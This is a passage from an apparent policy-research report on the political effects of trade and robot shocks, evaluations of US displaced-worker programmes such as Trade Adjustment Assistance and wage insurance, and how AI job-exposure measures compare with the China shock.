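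People in European regions exposed to import competition changed how they voted even if their own jobs were safe from it. This is a problem for any scheme that pays only displaced workers. A nurse who sees the local factory close receives nothing, but she may change her vote as much as a laid-off machinist who is compensated.

Robots seem to have had a similar effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) used age, sex, education and the region's earlier mix of jobs to predict which occupations each person would probably have held. They did not rely on people's current jobs because robots might already have pushed some of them into other work. They then combined the automation risk of the predicted occupations with the pace of robot adoption in the country. People who were more vulnerable by this measure gave more support to the radical right and, to a smaller extent, to the radical left.

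Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) reported that American areas with more robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated that Clinton would have won three more states if robots had been adopted more slowly, the same three as in the calculation about Chinese imports.

### Whether help for displaced workers changed votes

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) uses plant-level records to study how George W. Bush's vote share changed between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for jobs lost for other reasons. The penalty was smaller where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for compensation under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Equitable Growth adds that the penalty was larger where the government had rejected a greater share of applicants.

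*The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, by Kim and Pelc, maps American requests for trade protection, such as the extra duties that companies can seek against cheap imports. Among counties with similar trade shocks, fewer requests came from those with a history of successful TAA petitions. The result also held within the steel industry, a heavy user of these duties. Rejected petitions had no such effect.

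Ritchie and You (2021) found in *Trump and trade* that Trump did worse in 2016 where TAA had helped more workers, in both the Republican primary and the general election. Equitable Growth describes the effects as modest.

Approval of claims was not random in any of these three studies. A county with a well-organised union might file better petitions and also vote more Democratic, even if the money changed no one's vote. Politics also affected approvals. Between 1980 and 2005, a petition from a Democratic-voting state was about 10 percent less likely to succeed after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Margalit tested whether political favouritism explained his result and concluded that it did not, but the places he compared may still have differed in other ways.

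*Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) comes closer to a random test by using an examiner design. TAA had only 20 to 30 investigators, and some were consistently slower than others. The law gave them 40 days to decide a petition, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. Supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload, not location, so some counties happened to get slow investigators. In those counties, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more from the 2008 and 2012 elections to 2016, when Trump was the candidate.

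The effect was stronger where unions were more active and news of a delay could spread. In surveys, union members in the affected places became less trusting of the government and less supportive of American involvement abroad, but other residents did not. Supervisors also considered an investigator's experience with a company or industry, so assignment was not purely random, but Balcazar and Lee checked that an investigator's slowness was unrelated to the politics and economy of the places that filed the petitions. Their result shows the harm from late decisions, which is not quite the same as the benefit of prompt payment.

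Evidence from TAA layoffs also complicates the claim that job loss changes votes. People living near more of these layoffs became more protectionist, but their votes for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020 hardly changed. If the layoffs changed few votes, compensation could not have won many back.

TAA was too small to have changed the national reaction much. From 2004 to 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, in a decade when Chinese imports destroyed up to two million jobs. But its payments may have responded to imports more than the 2013 China study suggested. That study estimated each place's TAA money from its unemployment payments. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, used TAA petitions instead and found a response 1.7 to 3.3 times as large. That would raise the extra TAA money from 23 cents per resident to between 39 and 76 cents. The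 extra disability insurance money would still be 11 to 21 times as much, compared with 36 times in the original figures.

### British benefit cuts and the vote to leave

Britain provides a test in the opposite direction, because from 2010 its government cut housing benefit, tax credits, disability benefits and other support for people of working age. Beatty and Fothergill, who had earlier estimated hidden unemployment in the coalfields, calculated each district's loss, which ranged from less than £200 a year per working-age adult in the City of London to more than £900 in Blackpool.

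Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, used these figures to explain support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP). UKIP was an anti-system party by the definition above because its central aim was to leave the European Union. A district with average cuts gave UKIP roughly 4 points more in the 2014 European election than it would have without them, and roughly 12 points more in the last local elections before the referendum. Leave won by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, so a two-point shift would have reversed the result. Fetzer concludes that Remain could have won without the cuts, although this depends on how closely support for UKIP translated into votes to leave.

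The cuts fell most heavily on poor places with many claimants, including old industrial towns where people had other reasons to be angry. Fetzer relies on the fact that support for UKIP had followed similar trends in hard-hit and other districts before the cuts began. Any other cause would have to have hit the same districts at the same time, as rising concern about immigration plausibly did.

Surveys that followed the same people over several years strengthen the case. One of the cuts, known as the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit for social tenants with a spare room. Tenants who lost money because of it became more likely to support UKIP.

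Losing a benefit may provoke more anger than never having had it, so the British result does not show how grateful voters would be for a new programme. It does suggest that a government takes a political risk if it introduces generous support for displaced workers and withdraws it a few years later.

### "Burial insurance" and the appeal of tariffs

By the 1970s American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance", because it paid people after they lost their jobs but did nothing to save those jobs. Its early record supported their criticism. The government approved none of the first 26 applications, and the first approvals came only in November 1969, seven years after the law passed.

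TAA never became secure. It approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980, after which the Reagan administration cut the payments and judged claims more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to less than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Congress expanded the programme in 2009 but let it lapse in 2022, so it failed the fourth test of stability, its own survival. Congress had usually treated it as a bargaining chip in disputes over trade deals, and the people it helped at any one time were too few to defend it.

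Political attacks also weakened TAA while it was still open. Kim and Pelc found that, after controlling for party, workers filed fewer petitions in districts where their representatives had spoken or voted against the programme. As a result, fewer people received help, which made the programme easier to call useless. Workers in those districts also appear to have relied more on disability benefits.

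Some voters may want things that no payment can provide. In the places hit hardest by Chinese imports, white men without degrees became a smaller share of the local workforce. Compensation replaces some of a man's lost wage, but it doesn't restore his standing in the town. In *Protectionism under Trump*, Noland finds that the effect of trade exposure on the Republican vote in 2016 depended on race, diversity, education and age, and he rejects the idea that protectionism was purely a response to globalisation. He argues that public policy could soften a reaction to economic loss, but that it is unclear what policy could do if the cause is identity.

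Evidence from the 2018 and 2019 tariffs supports this view. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024) found that American tariffs did not bring back jobs in the places they protected, while foreign retaliation cost jobs, mainly in farming. Yet according to Equitable Growth, residents of the protected places became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. In a 2019 poll, 37 percent of Republican voters agreed that the tariffs hurt the United States more than China, but 80 percent favoured them. Voters seem to have rewarded Trump for taking their side, regardless of how the tariffs affected employment.

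Material losses still affected votes. Blanchard, Bown and Chor, in *Did Trump's Trade War Impact the 2018 Election?*, found that Republican House candidates lost support where foreign retaliation hit hardest. They attribute about a tenth of the national fall in the Republican vote between 2016 and 2018 to the trade war. Government subsidies to farmers for lost exports offset much of the political damage in the counties that received the most money, but only part of it overall. Farmers could collect the money and keep farming, unlike displaced workers who are asked to retrain for another trade.

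### What voters want done about AI

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Expectations for the country are gloomier. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth without creating jobs, based on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults.

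*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that about eight in ten adults think the government should make protecting American workers a priority, and the same proportion think it should prioritize keeping AI under human control. "Protecting workers" could mean paying them, retraining them or stopping employers from replacing them, so the finding gives little guidance on which policy people would accept.

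Some people are already trying to block AI itself. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes suburbs near Philadelphia where residents have put up signs against data centres, as anger spreads over layoffs linked to AI. A data centre gives protesters a local target that AI otherwise lacks. But residents may also object to its noise or its demand for electricity and water, so the number of protests is a poor measure of anger about jobs.

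Experiments can separate these motives because researchers choose what each person reads. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) told Americans about a fictional round of layoffs, varying the cause, and asked whether the government should do nothing, compensate the workers or restrict imports. Most kinds of layoff increased support for government action, and people leaned heavily towards restricting imports, most of all when the jobs had gone to a poorer country. Participants were not given the option of restricting the technology, so the experiment cannot show how many people would want to restrict AI.

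*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries that did ask about restricting AI at work. Respondents considered scenarios in which AI had different effects on jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected opinions across the political range, and radical-right supporters were as sensitive to it as anyone. The answers date from spring 2024, when few people had seen AI do much of a colleague's work.

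These results suggest that a promise of new jobs would reduce opposition more than many politicians assume, but respondents were reacting to hypothetical jobs. When new jobs eventually came to the towns hit by Chinese imports, few former factory workers got them.

There is less agreement about specific policies. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that tested 79 ideas, including wage insurance, special taxes on AI and a national investment fund, and showed people arguments for and against. CSAIP, which campaigns for sharing the gains from AI widely, found no consensus on what to do and acknowledges that it would be hard to win public support for some policies large enough to address the problem.

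## Programme evaluations: retraining, wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Congress has already tried several of the likely policies for AI job loss on workers displaced by trade. *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* (Solon and Gramm, 2026) argues that such efforts did little for the people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. That fairly describes some of the programmes, but not wage insurance, which seems to have got people back to work sooner and saved the government money.

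### Trade Adjustment Assistance from 1962 to 2022

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began as a proposal by David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, to help people who lost their jobs to imports. The federal commission he sat on in 1954 voted the plan down by 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy introduced a similar bill as a senator and, as president, got the programme into law in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Together with unemployment insurance, TAA could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and it paid benefits for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training.

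Nobody received anything for more than six years. Workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a trade agreement had caused the imports. According to Equitable Growth, the tariff commission interpreted this test even more strictly than Congress had written it.

The Trade Act of 1974 relaxed the test and gave officials 60 days to decide. The government then certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, before the Reagan administration cut the payments and began rejecting most petitions. Later Congresses extended the programme to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, then to employees of some suppliers, and in 2009 to service workers. The government certified about 280,000 people in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980.

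The expansions had expiry dates. Congress postponed an earlier phase-out due in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2021 the programme went back to roughly its 2002 rules, which excluded more than 40,000 people, many of them service workers, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). A year later it closed to new groups of workers, and Congress did not postpone the closure. The Department of Labor (2022) estimated that the closure affected nearly 100,000 workers a year.

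Some workers whose petitions had succeeded lost their help because they still had their jobs when the programme closed. They included about 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee and 1,300 at the car-parts maker Tenneco in Ohio. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that Congress still funds benefits for people who were already receiving them.

### How many displaced workers it reached

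The evidence that TAA missed most of the workers it was meant for is much stronger than the evidence that it did nothing for those it reached. Critics often made both complaints together.

TAA covered roughly 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 of them entered training. Equitable Growth compares these yearly figures with the total of up to 2 million jobs lost to the China shock, which makes the programme look even smaller than it was. If Chinese imports destroyed 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, the yearly loss was about 210,000 to 290,000. TAA covered roughly half that number, and the number entering training was about a fifth of it. Even these fractions overstate how many of the workers displaced by Chinese imports TAA reached, because the programme also served people who had lost jobs to imports from other countries.

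Only about half of the workers eligible for Trade Adjustment Assistance received a significant benefit such as training or income support, according to *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012). Before workers could get help, someone had to file a petition for the whole workplace, an investigator had to approve it, and the state had to get a list of names from the employer and write to everyone on it. Workers then had to enrol before strict deadlines. Many waited months or years between the layoff and the first service.

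The programme reached few workers but spent a lot on each. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each. Equitable Growth blames the narrow reach on officials and legislators who worried more about helping workers who should not qualify than about missing those who should.

### Why two studies of retraining disagree

The synthesis by D'Amico and Schochet covers the best-known evaluation of TAA, which the Department of Labor commissioned from the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. The law entitled every certified worker to help, so the researchers could not assign it at random. Instead, they matched participants from 25 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with unemployment insurance claimants in similar areas who did not qualify for TAA. The two groups were very similar in age, schooling, health,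 past pay and many other ways.

Participants earned less than the comparison group for the first two years, largely because so many of them were studying instead of working. About 66 percent took training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group. By the fourth year, participants were earning nearly as much as the comparison group. Of those who had trained for an occupation and had a job, only 37 percent were working in that occupation.

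The evaluators estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, counting lost earnings and the cost of the services. Participants themselves lost $26,837 of this, because their extra benefits did not make up for their lower pay. To come out ahead, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a far more favourable result by comparing workers whose TAA petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Payroll records for about 300,000 workers show that those who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages. A 2022 version of the paper reports the same total gain.

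| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Compared participants with | Similar people claiming unemployment insurance | Similar workers who drew a stricter investigator |
| Followed them for | Four years | Ten years |
| Effect on earnings | Up to $3,300 a year lower in the fourth year | About $50,000 higher in total |
| Main weakness | Participants may have had worse prospects | Covers only petitions that could have gone either way |

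The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. TAA's income support started when ordinary unemployment benefits ended, so it mostly went to people who had not found work quickly. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, 82.6 percent of participants in the evaluation used up their unemployment benefits, compared with 45.3 percent of the comparison group. Some participants used up their benefits because they were in training. Others may have been harder to employ for reasons that data on age and previous salary do not capture.

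The evaluators tested this by comparing participants only with people who had also used up their benefits. The gap in fourth-year earnings then disappeared, and the extra pay participants needed to break even fell from $2,124 to $757 a year. Hyman's workers did not choose their investigators, so his estimate should not have the same problem.

The evaluation also had little time to measure any benefit, because the average participant spent almost 80 weeks in the programme. About half of the trainees finished after the 2008–09 recession had begun, when employers were shedding staff, while people in the comparison group were more likely to have found jobs before it. The Heritage Foundation objects that the evaluators expected the recession to have lowered earnings in both groups. That is true, but people who started looking for work during the recession were still in a much worse position than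 those who already had jobs.

Even a longer follow-up might not have shown participants recovering their losses. Hyman found that the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. If the gains in the evaluation had also stopped then, a rough calculation suggests that participants would have needed to be about $6,000 a year ahead of the comparison group in years five to ten to recover their losses. They were not close to that in the fourth year.

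Hyman attributes the shrinking gains to skills that became obsolete. They faded only in states where training was short. He estimates that the extra earnings returned between 0 percent (breaking even) and 9.1 percent a year on the cost of training, income support and lost work. In places with high unemployment, workers who received TAA were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

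Other studies compare people who chose to train with people who did not. Reynolds and Palatucci found that TAA recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not, although they found no benefit from TAA as a whole. Goldman Sachs reported that displaced workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). These differences may reflect who signs up. A healthy 35-year-old who expects to work for another 30 years is more likely to enrol, and more likely to do well without training.

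Younger participants in the evaluation had caught up with the comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older participants were still behind after four years. The older group included some people who were never going to return to work, because the rules let those who expected to retire draw income support without training.

### How wage insurance works

Someone near the end of a career has little time to earn back the cost of a course. From 2002 TAA therefore offered workers aged 50 and over an alternative called wage insurance, which covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under the version that ran from 2009, the payment was:

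yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly wage − new yearly wage)

Suppose the machine operator earned $50,000 in the furniture factory and found a job that paid $40,000. She would receive half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. If the new job paid only $30,000, she would receive $10,000 and reach the programme's limit on total payments after one year. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

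Wage insurance pays a displaced worker only if she works, unlike disability insurance, which rewards her for staying out of substantial work. It also rewards her for finding a job quickly. The two-year benefit period began when she found a job or when her unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first, so a long search could use up part of the benefit.

Economists worried that wage insurance might lead workers to accept bad jobs they would otherwise have turned down, and that those workers might be stuck on low pay once the subsidy ended. But employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so a worker who takes a modest job early may do no worse than one who holds out for months.

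Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, evaluated wage insurance using records of 76,500 workers who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms that had applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). They compared people just over 50 with people just under 50, who could get training and income support but not wage insurance. The vocational grid for disability claims also becomes more lenient at 50, which could draw some people out of work at that age. The researchers therefore measured the change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, and subtracted it from the change among workers whose petitions had been approved.

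Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the fourth. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 that slightly younger workers earned on average. They earned more mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner. Their new jobs were about as good as those that younger workers found, and they were no more likely to change industry or move away.

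These are effects of being eligible, whether or not a worker claimed the benefit. A survey suggests that only 53 percent of eligible workers had heard of it.

### Whether wage insurance paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. It most likely spent about $2,970 per eligible worker on wage insurance and $149 on administration, leaving a net saving of roughly $7,700.

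TAA recipients could draw income support for more than two years, so getting one of them back to work saved the government more than it would for someone whose benefits end after 26 weeks. But lower spending on unemployment benefits made up only slightly more than half of the savings, and the extra tax revenue alone would have covered the cost of wage insurance. In the researchers' model of job search, shortening unemployment benefits to 26 weeks reduced the effect of wage insurance on time out of work by less than 7 percent.

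The study measures the effect on people who lost a job at about 50, so it doesn't show how younger workers would respond. A worker of 30 might use the subsidy to start again in a growing industry, or might settle too soon for a job with no future. There is even less evidence on better-paid workers. An accountant who lost a $90,000 job and found one at $60,000 would be above the programme's earnings limit and get nothing. The results don't show whether a $15,000 subsidy would have brought him back to work faster, or whether he would have taken the same job anyway.

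The programme was also tiny. Fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants qualified, and employers did not know which applicants did. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers might offer lower pay, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. Some subsidised workers would also take jobs that other people would have had, which a study of a small programme cannot detect.

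Trials elsewhere produced less impressive results. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities wage insurance covering 75 percent of the gap between their old and new wages, but they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many could not, and the effects were modest. Germany covered 50 percent of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few did. The early American version also had a 26-week deadline, and workers had to give up training to use it. Hardly anyone claimed it until Congress removed those conditions.

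*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that TAA training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The case for wage insurance is mainly that it works faster and costs less, but it does not help people who cannot find any job.

### Longer unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance helps people who have no job, but it can also prolong their unemployment. D'Amico and Schochet cite a 1997 review's estimate that each extra week of available benefits adds between 0.1 and 0.5 weeks of unemployment. Extending benefits from 26 weeks to 52 would therefore keep the average recipient out of work for roughly 3 to 13 weeks longer. That range is too wide to support firm conclusions. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) found an effect near the low end of the range among German workers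 in their forties.

Some people stay on unemployment benefits because they cannot find a job, not because they are delaying one. Ganong and Noel (2019) tracked the bank accounts of unemployed Americans and found that spending dropped by about 12 percent when benefits ran out, even though the date was predictable. People with enough savings would not have had to cut back so abruptly. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018) estimated that extended benefits prevented more than a million foreclosures during the Great Recession.

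Hyman and colleagues compare programmes by how much recipients gain for each dollar of net government spending. Most estimates for unemployment insurance fall between 40 cents and $1, compared with $2.70 for TAA training. Unemployment benefits look like poor value by this measure, but it probably misses some of their effects, such as reducing suicides or crime.

Longer unemployment benefits might keep some workers off the disability rolls if those workers turn to disability insurance when their benefits run out. Mueller, Rothstein and von Wachter (2016) tested this in the Great Recession, when Congress extended benefits to as much as 99 weeks, but unevenly and with several interruptions. They found no sign that running out of benefits led people to apply for disability insurance, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. Austria's four years of benefits could last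 until workers reached the age when the disability rules became easier, but an extra six months would not bring most Americans to an age when different rules apply.

### Training for particular industries

Sector-based training programmes start with employers in an industry that is hiring, such as health care or information technology, and train people for jobs those employers need to fill. They usually add coaching, help with practical problems such as childcare, and job placement, whereas many other programmes teach a skill and leave graduates to find an employer themselves. Equitable Growth supports investing in sector-based programmes to help displaced workers, though it prefers wage insurance for older workers.

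The evidence comes from randomised trials, so it is stronger than most research on training. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022) reviewed trials of several programmes and found that they raised earnings by about a tenth to more than a third, with some gains lasting for years. Much of the gain came from getting people into better-paying industries, which is also what many displaced workers need.

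These trials mostly enrolled young or low-paid adults, and turned away many applicants after screening for motivation and basic skills. A laid-off machine operator with 30 years of experience might find the course easier than a 22-year-old with no work history, but she would have fewer years to use the qualification, and employers might prefer the 22-year-old. The programmes are intensive and expensive. They also depend on the chosen industry having enough jobs, so a city that trained 10,000 people for the same kind of work could not expect the results of a trial that trained a few hundred.

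### Cash without conditions

The largest recent American trial of unconditional cash, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, and they kept the money whether or not they worked.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment lowered the share of people in the labour force by about 2 percentage points and reduced work by a little over an hour a week. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year compared with the other group, or about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received, so they were still much better off. The money did not clearly lead to better jobs. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but neither change lasted.

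The trial's participants had not recently lost a career, and they knew the payments would stop after three years. A displaced worker might use the money to search for longer, move or retrain, and a worker of 60 might use it to retire. The trial does show that $1,000 a month with no conditions did not cause a mass exit from work among younger adults. Disability insurance pays more, but a recipient can lose all of it by earning too much. Cash with no earnings limit avoids that problem.

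### Swedish job councils and European short-time work

Most American help starts after a worker has lost a job. In Sweden, employers and unions run job security councils, which contact people while they are still working out their notice. The council for white-collar staff in private firms dates from 1974, and a similar body for blue-collar workers followed in 2004. Employers fund the councils through a small levy on wages. A worker gets a coach, help with applications and sometimes a course or extra income. Nobody has to prove that imports or machines caused the layoff.

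Most people who use the councils find work within a year, but it is hard to tell how much the councils help. Most displaced Swedes find work fairly quickly anyway, and the councils cover nearly everyone at member firms, so there is no obvious group to compare users with fairly. The councils, training programmes, wage agreements and generally high employment may all have contributed to Sweden's relatively small earnings losses after mass layoffs.

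In the 1960s some American unions negotiated contracts that set up automation funds, run by labour, management and outside experts. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, the fund's leaders struggled at first but later worked out a better mix of retraining and help with moving, according to Equitable Growth. The funds only partly offset workers' losses.

Short-time work is meant to prevent layoffs. An employer that has too little work cuts everyone's hours, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. For example, if a factory with 100 employees needs only 80 percent of their hours, everyone can work four days a week instead of five, and no one has to be laid off. Germany used its scheme heavily in 2009 and again in 2020, when it covered about six million workers at the peak.

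Short-time work subsidies work best when the drop in orders is temporary. Giupponi and Landais (2023) found that Italian firms with access to the subsidy after the 2008 crisis cut hours and kept more people on, but the extra jobs disappeared when the subsidy ended. The subsidy had also kept workers in weaker firms when stronger ones might have hired them. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021) found that the French scheme saved jobs at firms that had suffered a severe drop in sales, while other firms took the money for hours they would have cut anyway. Neither study covers a permanent loss of work. Short-time work could still give people a few months to train or look for another job before theirs ends permanently, which is more notice than most American factory workers got.

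### Help for whole towns

None of these programmes replaces the property taxes or customers that a town loses when its factory closes. The United States has spent so little on places hurt by trade that researchers have almost nothing to evaluate. After NAFTA, Congress created a fund for loans and grants in counties that had lost jobs to the agreement. It received less than $45 million in all and took more than three years to start paying out, according to government auditors cited by Equitable Growth.

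Congress set up a larger programme for trade-hit communities in 2009 but had repealed it by 2012, saying it duplicated another agency's work. The auditors visited six communities that had lost many jobs to imports and found that the available aid was small and short-term compared with the task of rebuilding a local economy.

The best long-run American evidence comes from a much bigger effort, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams, roads and power lines across a poor region of the South from the 1930s. Kline and Moretti (2014) found that the region's factory jobs kept growing even after the subsidies had largely ended, but its gains in farm employment did not last. They also concluded that much of the growth in factory jobs came at the expense of other parts of the country. That may not have mattered to the valley's residents, but it means a programme can rescue one town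 without adding many jobs nationally.

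## AI exposure and hiring data: which findings carry over

Most of the evidence on job loss and benefits comes from people who lost work to imports, robots or plant closures. AI may displace different workers, in different places and at a different speed, so the older findings carry over only where the circumstances are similar. Economists usually begin the comparison with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. High exposure does not mean the job will disappear. If software halves the time it takes to prepare a tax return, an accounting firm may employ fewer accountants, or cut its prices and prepare more returns.

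### How researchers measure exposure

The best-known ratings date from 2023. Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, a team of OpenAI and academic researchers, had human experts and an early version of GPT-4 judge whether AI could cut the time needed for each task by at least half. For some tasks a chatbot would be enough, while others would also need software that someone had yet to build around it. The usual score gives half weight to the tasks that need extra software:

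exposure = share of tasks a chatbot alone could halve + ½ × share it could halve with extra software

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for three of them, four would need extra software to get the same saving, and AI could do little for the other three. Tasks that need extra software count half, so her exposure score is 0.3 + ½ × 0.4, or 0.5. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) places the top quarter of scores at 0.49 and above, so she would count as highly exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives are also in the top quarter, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

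The 2023 ratings are now mostly of historical interest because the raters were judging far weaker models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard coding test in 2023 and 71.7 percent a year later. By late 2026, AI agents could complete many steps of a long software project, and companies were selling much of the extra software that the raters had to imagine. If the bookkeeper's four software-dependent tasks counted in full, her score would rise to 0.7. The ranking of occupations has probably stayed more accurate than the scores, since AI can still do writing tasks more easily than physical ones such as lifting a patient.

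Newer measures use records of how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on which work tasks people bring to Claude. On this measure, the top quarter of scores in California starts at 0.107. The two scales are not identical, but the gap suggests that people used AI for much less than the raters had thought possible. Claude's users are disproportionately software developers, so the data may miss AI use in other occupations.

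Researchers at the New York Fed (2026) score a task higher if people mostly use AI to automate it than if they mostly use AI as an assistant. Even this score does not measure job loss. In the New York Fed's region, significantly more firms reported retraining workers in exposed occupations than reported cutting back on hiring.

### The case that AI will do less harm than Chinese imports

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) that comparing the two should reassure people. It compares workers who are exposed to AI, according to the Eloundou ratings, with the 5 percent of workers whose industries faced the largest growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007.

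| | China shock: most exposed 5% of workers | AI: workers with at least half of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| No education beyond high school | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

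A stricter definition of AI exposure makes the contrast sharper. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, and nearly two-thirds of that group are among the top third of earners. Americans have become better educated since the 1990s, but the gap remains when EIG compares each group with other workers from the same period.

Pay and education matter because the best-paid factory workers recovered from the China shock while the lowest-paid did not. EIG cites similar evidence from the Great Recession and the decline of coal. Geography matters because local economies can absorb scattered losses. Even outside recessions, about 30 million American jobs end each year through layoffs and closures, and most of the affected workers find new jobs. EIG argues that the one to two million jobs lost to Chinese imports would have done much less damage if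 they had been spread evenly across the country.

The education figures are less comforting when converted to numbers of people. If 27 percent of workers are exposed and 17 percent of those have no education beyond high school, this less-educated group makes up 4.6 percent of the workforce, or about seven million people. EIG's entire China-shock group was about six million people. An office clerk with a high-school diploma may therefore face much the same difficulties as a furniture worker did, even though the average exposed worker is better placed.

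The people who lose jobs may also differ from those with high exposure scores. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, projects that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the lowest-paid 40 percent of jobs, mainly in office support, retail, sales, transport and logistics. The projection covers other kinds of automation and broader economic trends as well as AI, so it does not directly contradict EIG. It does show that a highly exposed worker, such as a lawyer, can keep her job while a less exposed warehouse clerk loses his.

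The two shocks also affect skilled workers differently. Imports hit particular industries, so an accountant at a failing furniture company could take the same skills to a hospital. AI affects particular kinds of work, so if software replaces the accountant at the furniture company, the hospital can buy it too. Highly paid workers fared better in the 2000s partly because other employers still wanted their skills. That finding carries over to AI only if accountants can move into work that AI does not do, or if cheaper accounting creates enough demand to keep them employed.

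### If AI displaces more people, or does it faster

EIG says it could be wrong if AI displaces far more people than imports did, or displaces them much faster, since an employer may only have to install a program.

Suppose Chinese imports cost the average commuting zone 1 percent of its jobs and losses were proportional to exposure. The ten most exposed zones would have lost 5.8 percent. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, so AI would have to destroy about 4.8 percent of the jobs in the average zone to cause the same loss in those ten. That would be nearly eight million of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States, which is less than a fifth of the jobs in EIG's broadest exposed group. Almost every town in the country would then be losing jobs on the scale of the places that the China shock hit hardest, and there would be few thriving places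 to move to.

EIG answers that a very large shock would be easier for the government to fight. Cutting interest rates did little for a single furniture town, but it could help if spending fell everywhere at once. This argument is persuasive for businesses that lose customers after mass layoffs. Lower interest rates would not help a bookkeeper much if employers no longer needed bookkeepers, though they might encourage other employers to hire her. EIG also expects rapid economic growth to create demand for other workers.

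On speed, EIG points out that data centres take time to build and that equipment prices have surged. Surveys of employers also suggest that AI is spreading unevenly. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that about 20 percent of American firms were using AI in the Census Bureau's mid-2026 survey. More than 40 percent of employed people reported using generative AI at work. This household-survey figure is higher partly because large firms, which employ many people, are more likely to adopt AI. Most adopters use it either for only one or two functions or occasionally for a wider range of tasks.

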